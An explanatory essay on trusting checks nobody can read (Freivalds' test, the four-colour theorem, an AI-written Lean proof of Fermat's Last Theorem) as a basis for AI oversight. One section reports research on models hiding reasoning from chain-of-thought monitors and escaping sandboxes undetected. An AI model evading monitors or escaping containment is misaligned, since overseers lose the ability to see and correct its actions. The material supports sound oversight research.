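# When Oversight Can Rely on Checks Whose Content No Human Understands

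## What it means to trust a check that nobody can read

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it is doing and stepping in when it does something wrong. Much of this work is reading. An engineer reads the code that a model wrote, a reviewer goes through the steps of its argument, and a company may have a second AI model read the first one's actions as they happen. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended.

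A computer can check and accept a mathematical proof several million lines long, and mathematicians can then rely on the theorem even though no one has followed the proof. An unreadable check is one whose verdict people can use even though no one has understood the content being checked. Mathematicians and computer scientists have used such checks for about fifty years. They matter for AI because AI systems produce far more than anyone can read, and because much of what happens inside them never takes a readable form. It is hard to say when such a verdict deserves trust, especially when the system that supplied the content is more capable than the people checking it and may be trying to get them to accept something false.

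### Four things a person might understand

"Nobody understands it" is imprecise, because there are several things a person might or might not understand. Suppose a company claims that its lift-control program never opens the doors between floors, and supports the claim with a million-line proof that a computer has checked and accepted. A customer might understand the claim, the evidence (the million lines), the checking procedure (the rules by which the computer accepts or rejects each line), or the reason the procedure works (an argument that those rules never lead from true statements to a false one).

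When a check is unreadable, people give up understanding the evidence, but they can still understand the claim being checked, the procedure, and why the procedure works. Losing any of these would be much worse. Someone who does not understand the claim does not know what she has accepted, and someone who does not know the procedure cannot tell whether the company ran it or something else. If nobody knows why the procedure works, the only reason to trust it is that it has been right before. Somebody has to understand each of these three things, but it need not be the same person.

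### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that is simple enough to follow completely, even though the evidence goes unread. It concerns matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To get one entry of the product AB, you multiply a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and add up the results. If A and B each have n rows and n columns, the product has n² entries and each takes n multiplications, so the schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications, or a billion when n = 1,000. Cleverer methods need fewer, but for every known method the number grows faster than n².

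Suppose someone claims that a matrix C equals AB. The tester tosses a coin n times and writes down the results as a column r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result to get A(Br). She also multiplies C by r, and rejects C if Cr differs anywhere from A(Br). Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, and each round has three such products, so a round takes about three million multiplications for n = 1,000 and doesn't require her to compute AB.

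If C is right, the two columns agree for every r, because A(Br) = (AB)r. If C is wrong, the table of errors D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, in some row j and column k. The wrong C passes only if Dr is zero in every row, including row j. Suppose the tester tosses the coin for position k last, when the other terms in row j already add up to some number s. The row total is then s if the last coin gives 0, and s plus the nonzero error if it gives 1. These totals differ, so at most one of them is zero. Whatever the earlier coins gave, the test therefore detects the error with probability at least 1/2.

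A two-by-two example meets the bound exactly. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C has 51 instead of 50 but is otherwise correct. With r = (0, 1), the tester gets A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), so she rejects C. She also rejects it with r = (1, 1), which gives (41, 93) and (41, 94). But with r = (1, 0) both results are (19, 43), and with r = (0, 0) both are zero, so she misses the mistake with two of the four possible columns.

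One round is therefore weak evidence, but the tester can repeat it with fresh coin flips. A wrong C passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most (1/2)^20, or one in 1,048,576. For n = 1,000, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. If C passes them all, the tester has excellent grounds for accepting it without knowing how anyone arrived at it or why any entry has the value it does.

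The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that a wrong C passes the check. The chance that a C which passed is wrong is different, because it also depends on how often the supplier hands over wrong ones. If a supplier sends only wrong tables, every table that passes is wrong, and a supplier who can try a million times has a fair chance of getting a wrong one accepted.

### Prover, verifier and what the verdict rests on

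Computer scientists call arrangements like this one proof systems, in which a prover supplies a claim with evidence and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept it. A proof system is sound if the verifier rejects false claims, always or with a stated high probability, whatever the prover does. It is complete if the verifier accepts true claims that the prover supports honestly. Freivalds' test is perfectly complete because it never rejects a correct C. After 20 rounds, its soundness error, the chance of accepting a wrong C, is below one in a million.

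The guarantee holds "whatever the prover does" only if all the matrices are settled before the verifier draws r. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes this requirement when it uses Freivalds' test as a model for how a person might check a language model's answer. If the prover in the small example knows that r will be (1, 1), it can offer a C whose second row is (44, 49) instead of (43, 50). The two errors cancel, so the row still adds up to 93 and C passes every time. The prover can cheat in the same way if it can guess the output of the random-number generator that produces r.

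The random source thus belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that has to work correctly for a verdict to be reliable, including software, hardware, axioms and people. For Freivalds' test, the trusted base also includes the arithmetic, since rounding errors could make a correct C look wrong, and the short proof about the last coin. The method is attractive because it doesn't require trust in the prover, so the trusted base can stay small and simple even when the prover is enormous and possibly hostile.

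The specification is the precise statement of the claim, as distinct from the evidence for it. Here it is the equation AB = C. If a clerk typed a wrong figure into A, the test will still pass C when it is the correct product of the mistyped A and B, and running more rounds won't reveal the mistake. Zhang and colleagues note the same gap in systems that turn an ordinary mathematical argument into a formal one for a computer to check. The computer checks the formal theorem exactly, but that theorem may not match what the original argument was about.

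The trusted base also includes the people who carry out the checks, and they make mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a perfectly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person executes each check correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then fails a round with probability at least c(1 − q), so it passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). For Freivalds' test, where q = 1/2, and a person who executes nine checks in ten correctly, the bound per round rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Over 20 rounds, the probability that a wrong C passes is still at most about one in 156,000. But a single failed round ends the review, and the chance that this person executes all 20 rounds correctly may be as low as 12 per cent, so the model no longer guarantees that a correct C will usually pass.

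More checking therefore guards better against false claims but also gives true ones more chances to fail by accident. For one case with tables of 20 rows, Zhang and colleagues ask for at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a false product and at least a 90 per cent chance of accepting a true one. Five rounds of Freivalds' test meet both targets, with bounds of 3.3 and 91.1 per cent. Four rounds accept false products too often, and six reject true ones too often. Multiplying the matrices outright, with the same total effort, misses the first target at 6.2 per cent. They assumed, rather than measured on people, how taxing each task is, so the case proves only that several easy checks can beat one hard one.

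Freivalds' test also benefits from an unusual property of the problem it checks. A single wrong entry among a million makes at least half of all possible tests fail. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If one requirement fails, a random pick has a one in a hundred chance of finding it, and an organizer who carries out nine checks in ten correctly would need 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of a false acceptance to 5 per cent. She would do better to go through the whole list once. For an unreadable check to take little work, the claim needs some mathematical structure that makes an error in one place show up almost everywhere, and most claims lack it.

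### Worst-case guarantees and measured reliability

The error bound of 1/2 is a worst-case guarantee, meaning it holds for every prover and every input the theorem covers. It applies whether the mistake in C is accidental or a deliberate forgery.

Someone could instead train a neural network to check matrix products, using many right and wrong examples, until it accepts only one wrong product in a million fresh test cases. This is measured reliability, an error rate observed on test examples, and it holds only for cases like those tested. The figure looks the same as the one for 20 rounds of Freivalds' test, but a prover could search for wrong products that the network happens to accept. Those cases would not be like the ones tested, and nobody can say how often the prover would succeed.

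The worry has some basis in experience. Language models that grade other models' answers generally agree well with human preferences, but Zhang and colleagues note that they also favour answers because of their position or length, or because the grader wrote them. High average agreement can hide a bias that a prover could exploit. Their protocol therefore lets a model serve as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim is bounded, whatever strategy the prover uses.

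That rule is demanding because someone has to prove the bound separately for each kind of task, and the claim has to be definitely true or false, as AB = C is. "This assistant will not deceive its users" can't be stated as precisely, and for claims like it, measured reliability may be the only evidence available. That can be enough where nothing is trying to get around the check.

The unreadable checks that matter most for AI use four kinds of signal. With a formal proof, a program confirms every step of an argument written in a logical language, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of computer-checked proof. In a long debate, two AI systems dispute a claim at a length no judge could follow, and the judge settles only a small piece of the dispute. The other two signals come from a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing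 an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers to predict a label, such as whether a statement is a lie. An unlabelled feature is a pattern in the activations that people can measure but have given no human meaning, and a monitor can raise an alarm when such patterns look unusual. Proofs and debates can come with worst-case guarantees, while probes and unlabelled features have so far had only measured reliability.

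### The decline of readable reasoning

For a few years AI developers had something much easier to work with, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many recent models write out in ordinary language before they act. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better when they read this text than when they see only a model's actions. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned early on that this advantage might depend on how developers trained their models. Even training that rewards only a good-looking final answer could put pressure on the reasoning behind it.

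In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a reassuring finding, summed up in its title. By December the news was less reassuring. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

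The institute's researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models tested earlier had only solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

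In another experiment, the researchers had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts got out without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The conditions were harsh, because the institute used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the count leaves out the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. Still, the result shows how measured reliability tends to fail, since anyone who had relied on the rate measured with earlier models would have been badly wrong about this one.

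OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines the source of the change. Models that are better at predicting text after their first stage of training are also better at reasoning without writing anything down, and some architecture changes further improve this ability. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models produced, can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers say both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they suggest that models become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

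AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, though its researchers see no sign of the trend reversing on its own. Written reasoning never came with a worst-case guarantee, since a model's explanation of an answer may not describe how it reached that answer. If less of the reasoning appears in words, an overseer still has the system's actions, any proofs the system can attach to its claims, and its activations, but a person could read very little of that.

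## The four-colour theorem: can a proof that nobody has read give knowledge?

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. No person could check their whole proof, and philosophers soon argued about what kind of knowledge it gave.

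### What Appel and Haken did

Georges Gonthier explains in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that the outline of the proof goes back to a failed proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries, counting the surrounding sea as a country. We can assume that exactly three borders meet at every corner. If the map has F countries, Euler's formula (corners plus countries minus borders equals 2) then implies that the countries have 6F − 12 sides in total. The average is below six, so at least one country has five sides or fewer.

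Suppose a country in the smallest map that needs five colours has four neighbours. We can erase its borders with two suitably chosen opposite neighbours, merging the three countries into one. The new map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. When we put the borders back, those two neighbours have the same colour, so the four neighbours use at most three colours and one is left for the country in the middle. The original map therefore didn't need five colours, which is a contradiction. This method fails for a country with five neighbours, because they may still use all four colours. Kempe thought he could always free a colour by swapping two colours in part of the map, but he overlooked that one swap can interfere with another, and nobody noticed the mistake for ten years.

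Appel and Haken replaced the troublesome five-sided country with a long list of larger groups of countries, called configurations. They had to show that each configuration was reducible, meaning that no smallest counterexample can contain it, for much the same reason that none can contain a four-sided country. They also had to show that the list was unavoidable, meaning that every smallest counterexample contains at least one configuration on the list. Together these results rule out a smallest counterexample, and therefore any counterexample.

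A computer tested reducibility, using about 1,200 hours of machine time. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take a person five years of full-time work. They proved unavoidability by hand. They gave each country a charge of six minus its number of sides, which makes the charges add up to 12. They then moved charge between countries under 487 rules that keep the total the same. Because the total stays positive, some country must end up with a positive charge, and they checked about 10,000 kinds of neighbourhood to show that a configuration from the list always appears near it.

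The proof that Appel and Haken published in December 1977 has a list of 1,482 configurations. Their preprint of July 1976 had 1,936, but before publication they removed repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones. They later cut the list to 1,405. Other accounts give different figures. The philosophers Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, and Cook, in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, give 1,834, while Steinberger, in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), gives 1,476. The theorem doesn't depend on the number, since any list that is both reducible and unavoidable will do.

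### The half that people could read

*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reports Appel's recollection of an early talk on the proof at Berkeley, where the audience split by age. People over forty could not believe a proof by computer, and people under forty could not believe one that took 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger group had reason to doubt those pages, because Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking them before the announcement and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but fifty herself, leaving the rest for Appel and Haken to repair. But more than thirty years later, Steinberger wrote that apparently nobody had ever fully checked the 487 rules independently.

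The graph theorists Robertson, Sanders and colleagues wrote in the 1990s that the proof had still not won full acceptance. They had tried to work through it themselves and given up after a week. The half done by hand worried them most, so they spent a year building a new proof with 633 configurations and 32 rules, and used a computer for both halves. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* later gave a longer list of 2,822 configurations, all of which pass a simpler kind of test that needs no additional safety check. Lengthening the list to simplify the test is worthwhile if nobody is going to read the list anyway.

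In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy had asked for a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs "yes". Gonthier came close to this in 2005 using the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. He had started in 2000 by trying to prove that part of the Robertson team's code was correct. He succeeded, but later recalled that he then had to ask whether his definition of "correct" was itself right. He therefore formalized the whole theorem, so that only its statement needed human judgement.

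To confirm that the theorem Coq checked is the four-colour theorem, a person has to read about 230 lines of definitions. The other 60,000 or so lines need no review. The definitions require each country to be in one piece, and they don't count two countries as neighbours if they meet only at a corner. If either condition were missing, the statement would be false and Coq would not accept any proof of it. A definition that covers too few maps is more dangerous, because Coq would give no warning. For example, if the definition of a map had accidentally covered only maps with fewer than ten countries, Coq would have accepted a proof of a much weaker theorem.

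The trusted base still includes the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that built it. Gonthier points out that none of these was made for this theorem, and that other users test them all the time.

### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979, when only the original proof existed, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting it changed what mathematics is. Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument in roughly these steps:

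1. A proof, as people traditionally understand it, is convincing, surveyable and formalizable. People can be persuaded by it, look it over, and write it out in a formal language.
2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalizable, but nobody can survey it, because no one could go through the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians therefore rely on the computer, and their confidence in computers rests on experience with machines and programs.
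4. So they know the four-colour theorem partly from experience, and the concept of proof has to change to make room for experiments.

If Tymoczko was right, mathematicians could no longer hold that they know every theorem a priori, that is, by reasoning alone. He also thought they would have to stop believing that mathematics is more certain than any natural science.

The demand for surveyability is hard to reconcile with how mathematicians already work. In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) points out that they rely on tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and he asks why they shouldn't rely on some software too. Referees also can't always finish checking a proof. Twelve of them worked for four years on Thomas Hales's computer-aided proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. They gave up at "99 percent" certainty, according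 to *Science*.

Tymoczko's second premise depends on what "surveying" means. Secco and Pereira find that he uses the word variously to mean taking in a proof at a glance, checking it step by step, or doing the calculations by hand. They borrow the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof lacks local surveyability but has a good deal of global surveyability, because a patient reader can see why a reducible and unavoidable list would prove the theorem.

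Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof too complex for me to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is one that a computer produces. That seems right, and it means we don't need a new concept of proof. But Teller's reply doesn't explain how anyone knows that the computer has produced a proof, which is the part of Tymoczko's argument that matters for oversight.

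Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that the grounds for accepting the theorem were partly empirical but denied that this was new. Someone who does a long calculation on paper also relies on having copied the figures correctly and having been alert enough to notice a slip. E. R. Swart similarly argued that a proof by cases has the same form whether the list of cases is short enough to check in one's head or so long that it takes a computer.

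The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko in 2008 that people know a theorem proved by computer only a posteriori, from experience. But he didn't accept Tymoczko's conclusion that this makes the theorem less certain. A computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Burge on relying on a computer

Tyler Burge rejected the third premise in 1998. His argument starts with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof can use a lemma she remembers proving that morning without first needing evidence that her memory is reliable. Her ground for believing the lemma is the reasoning she remembers. If she had to count her memory as empirical evidence, almost no proof would give a priori knowledge, since nobody can keep a long argument in mind all at once.

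Burge relies here on a distinction between justification and entitlement. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* describes this distinction as the basis for most of his arguments in the volume under review. Someone with a justification can cite good reasons for a belief, while someone with an entitlement may hold the belief without being able to cite any, until something gives her cause for doubt. Burge extended entitlement to beliefs based on what other people say. As Malmgren (2006) explains his view, if a speaker knows something a priori and all goes well, the listener comes to know it a priori too.

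Burge then treated Appel and Haken's computer in the same way. It carried out reasoning that they understood and could have done themselves, given enough time, so they were entitled to accept its output unless they had reason to think it was malfunctioning. A thermometer is different because its reading doesn't replace anyone's reasoning. Burge also considered a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Her record may give others good reason to believe her, but only in the way that a weather forecaster's record gives them reason to believe a forecast.

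### An opaque prover with a transparent checker

Duede and Davey apply this to AI. They imagine a neural network that has learned to tell which graphs (networks of points and lines) can be coloured with four colours, and has never made a mistake on test cases. It classifies every graph on Appel and Haken's list as four-colourable. (The 1976 program tested reducibility, a different and harder property, but the argument doesn't depend on this difference.) Nobody knows what procedure the network follows, so on Burge's view it hasn't reasoned on anyone's behalf. Its record, like the genius's, gives strong inductive grounds for belief, but Duede and Davey don't count belief on those grounds as mathematical knowledge.

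Duede and Davey argue that people can use a proof checker to come to know a theorem a priori, even when an AI system produced it with a proof far too long to read, if three conditions hold. First, the AI system can be completely opaque, but it must store the actual proof in formal steps, since a report that a proof exists isn't enough. Second, the checker must be transparent, which means that people understand both the rules it follows and how its code carries them out. At any moment they could in principle say that it is now checking step 15,435 and confirming that the step follows by a particular rule. Third, they must have no reason to think that the checker or the computer is malfunctioning.

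The condition about malfunction is the most open to attack. Duede and Davey accept that someone has to test a computer before relying on it this way, but they say the tests only show that it can do our reasoning, and the reasoning itself is the ground for belief. A critic can reply that a person who skipped the tests would not be justified in believing the output, so the tests must be part of her grounds. The comparison with memory is weak here, because nobody tests their memory before first using it. Gonthier wrote that a checker's validity can be "ascertained empirically", by running it on many inputs. This objection seems strong enough to leave doubt about whether the knowledge is a priori.

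Calling the knowledge a priori would make little practical difference, since it doesn't make the checker any less likely to fail. But entitlement is a risky basis for oversight because it lasts only as long as nobody has a reason for doubt. If a capable AI system may try to get a false claim accepted, its overseer has a reason for doubt from the start. Checkers can have bugs, and such a system could look for them. The overseer therefore needs positive evidence that the checker works.

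The network and the checker still differ despite the objection. Even if both had perfect records, the record would be the only reason to trust the network, whereas people can also inspect the checker's rules and code and explain why it should reject a false claim.

### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

Many mathematicians who disliked the 1976 proof didn't doubt the theorem. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy reflected a desire to understand the proof and had little to do with whether it was correct. Four years later Thomas, who had helped write the second proof, still described the result as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Cook thinks that everyone now accepts the theorem but that nobody has found a proof that lets a reader see why four colours are enough.

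A short proof can leave the same gap. In July 2026 someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, found with Anthropic's Fable model. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that a brief calculation confirms it. Even so, the mathematician Terence Tao said that presented this way it looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote his own account to digest it. Anyone with the training can survey the whole calculation and still not see where the counterexample came from or understand why the result holds.

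For mathematics this is a serious loss. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness isn't enough to make a proof valuable, because mathematicians want to understand the structures they study. They cite Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about a machine that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought such a machine would be a disaster for mathematics, since mathematicians develop most of their ideas and methods while looking for proofs. In *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked readers whether a computer-checked proof of P ≠ NP would satisfy them if they couldn't understand it.

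An overseer can usually do without that satisfaction. Someone deciding whether to install a lift-control program needs to know that the doors never open between floors. If the claim is the right one and the check is sound, understanding the proof wouldn't change her decision. To accept or reject a definite claim, an overseer needs to understand what it means and know whether it is true.

Understanding why a claim is true matters when the claim fails or circumstances change. Suppose an engineer fits a new door motor and the old proof no longer passes. The checker can show which step failed, but not whether the doors are now dangerous or the proof only needs a small repair. To find out, she has to know what the doors' safety depended on. She needs the same knowledge to notice that the original claim left something out, such as what the doors do in a power cut.

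## Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of computer-checked proof

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, spent a year repairing a gap that a reviewer had found, and published a correct version in 1995. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a version that a computer can check from beginning to end. Anthropic's model Claude had written the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days. This is the kind of case Duede and Davey describe, an opaque prover with a transparent checker.

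### How Lean checks a proof

Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq, which Gonthier used for the four-colour theorem. Lean is also a programming language, and it checks proofs much as many languages check ordinary code. In those languages every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "piece of text", and the language rejects a program that puts text where a number should go. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type too, and a proof of the statement is a value, or "term", of that type. To check a proof, Lean checks that the term has the right type.

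What the term looks like depends on the statement. A proof of "A and B" is a pair, made of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that some number has a certain property consists of a particular number, called a witness, and a proof that this number has the property. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives a two-line example of the last kind in his talk *Lean*:

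```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines "n is odd" to mean that n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. In the second line, the statement "3 is odd" comes after the colon and its proof comes after `:=`. The proof uses 1 as the value of k, and the command `decide` makes Lean check by calculation that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If someone changes the 1 to 2, Lean rejects the proof because 3 does not equal 2 × 2 + 1.

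To prove that the square of every odd number is odd, you write one short function that covers all of the infinitely many cases. It takes any odd number n with its witness k, where n = 2k + 1, and returns 2k² + 2k as the witness for n², because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

People rarely write long terms by hand. They write commands like `decide`, and other parts of Lean turn these into terms. Those parts are complicated and may contain mistakes, but a small program called the kernel checks every finished term against its statement. The kernel applies only a fixed set of rules. One rule is that a function from proofs of A to proofs of B, applied to a proof of A, gives a proof of B. Nobody has to trust the commands or whoever wrote them, although a bug in the kernel could still let a false theorem through.

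Mathematicians were already using Lean to check proofs that they didn't fully understand. Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to verify and simplify it. According to Lean's developers (2026), the team did this without fully understanding the proof.

### The eleven-day proof

Mathematicians had expected the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. A Lean proof must spell out every step down to the axioms, including the obvious steps that mathematicians skip and the earlier results they cite when writing for human readers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize the theorem since 2024. Its funding runs to 2029, by which time it aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

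Claude's first attempts failed because its agents, copies of the model working in parallel, lost track of the state of the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes the attempt that succeeded. Dozens of agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores a tree of statements with Fermat's theorem at the top. An agent could prove a statement by assuming the ones directly below it, which agents then had to prove. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement at the top, though they occasionally suggested priorities. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. It is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

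The agents also wrote some false statements. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after arguing that it held in one case, but another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. A mistake like this wastes time but can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel won't accept a proof of a false lemma.

Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately, so after the platform marked the theorem as proved, the team still had to rule out a circle in which two theorems each relied on the other. They recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built the whole tree as a single Lean project. They set the build to fail if the final theorem used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, or if the word `sorry`, which Lean users write in place of a missing proof, appeared anywhere. They also ran the proof through nanoda, a second kernel that other programmers had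 written independently in another language, and it accepted everything.

Checking a proof of this size takes a large computer. Buzzard writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that Anthropic asked him to look at the code and his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a 96-core machine. A full build takes nearly six hours on a machine of that size. An auditor who distrusted Anthropic would want to use someone else's machine, and could, because the proof is public.

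### What a person still had to read

The three axioms are the shortest part. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty collection, even without a rule for choosing. The third makes objects equal when mathematicians decide to treat them as the same, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Mathlib relies on the same three. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and it's important to look at the list because anyone can add an axiom to a Lean project, including a false one.

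Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, gives the full text of the theorem's statement in Lean. For natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3 and a, b and c are each greater than 0, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Anyone who knows a little Lean can read this in a minute, but the small conditions matter. Buzzard gives a version that looks right but omits the requirement that a, b and c be greater than 0. That version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it.

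As with the definitions in Gonthier's proof, an error that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. The theorem requires n to be greater than 2. If someone had also required n to be less than 3, no whole number would meet both conditions, so the statement would cover no cases and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The reader also has to know what the symbols mean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something, warns that a user can redefine the natural numbers or the operations on them. A statement may then look like Fermat's Last Theorem but mean something else. In a project of 13 million lines, such a redefinition could be almost anywhere.

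A tool called the comparator, from the Lean Focused Research Organization, deals with this problem. Someone writes the statement in a separate reference file that imports only Mathlib, so nothing in the AI system's code can affect what the symbols mean there. The comparator then checks that the theorem in the project matches the one in the reference file and that its proof uses no extra axioms, and it rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The proof of Fermat's theorem passed all of these checks. The project's build also derives Mathlib's own version of the statement, which Mathlib's maintainers had checked. A person can therefore read a few lines in the reference file and rely on definitions that many mathematicians already use.

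The definitions Claude made up along the way don't affect what the final theorem means. The most important one defines what it means for an elliptic curve, which comes from a kind of cubic equation, to be "modular". Wiles's argument depends on showing that certain elliptic curves are modular. The textbook account Claude followed defines modularity through several equivalent geometric properties, while Claude's definition requires certain numbers from the curve to match the coefficients of a highly symmetric function. Asher, who used AI agents to compare the code with the published papers, found no Lean proof that connects the two definitions. That gap matters to someone who wants to cite Claude's work for the modularity of elliptic curves, but not to someone who only wants Fermat's theorem, because the theorem's statement doesn't mention modularity.

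Few people could read much of the rest anyway. Claude itself, when asked to assess the proof, called it "not readable as mathematics". About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and the released version has no comments. The proof is also fragile. Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib meant changing about a quarter of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair.

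### Five minutes with a 1,076-line file

Buzzard had used the same division of labour on a much smaller proof, which he describes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). In July a colleague told him that Sol, an OpenAI model, had answered a 60-year-old question from Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. Grothendieck had asked whether something similar holds for group schemes, which are more general, and Sol had found one where it fails.

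The colleague sent a 12-page explanation. Buzzard replied that he did not read informal mathematics from AI systems and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file written by Anthropic's Fable model. Before compiling it, he scanned it for commands that might damage his computer, since Lean code can run any program. In under five minutes he had checked that the theorem was that a counterexample exists, that it was stated using only concepts from Mathlib, and that the proof compiled. He then knew that the counterexample was right. The Lean community's checklist also includes checking the axioms.

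Five minutes was enough because Mathlib already had all the concepts that the statement needed. The statement also had no large assumption, which is another thing to look for. In May, the company Logical Intelligence had sent Buzzard a formalization of an AI-generated counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. It showed only that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory, whose proof takes more than a hundred pages. A month later, a researcher at OpenAI used Sol to remove the assumption, which took 1.2 million lines.

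In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Buzzard, in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean file contains only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proved its main theorem.

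### A theorem that takes thousands of lines to state

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing any two in succession gives another in the collection, and each can be undone. Finite simple groups don't break down into smaller groups, and they are the building blocks of all finite groups. Mathematicians spent decades proving that their list of these groups was complete. The list has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The proof fills about 15,000 pages.

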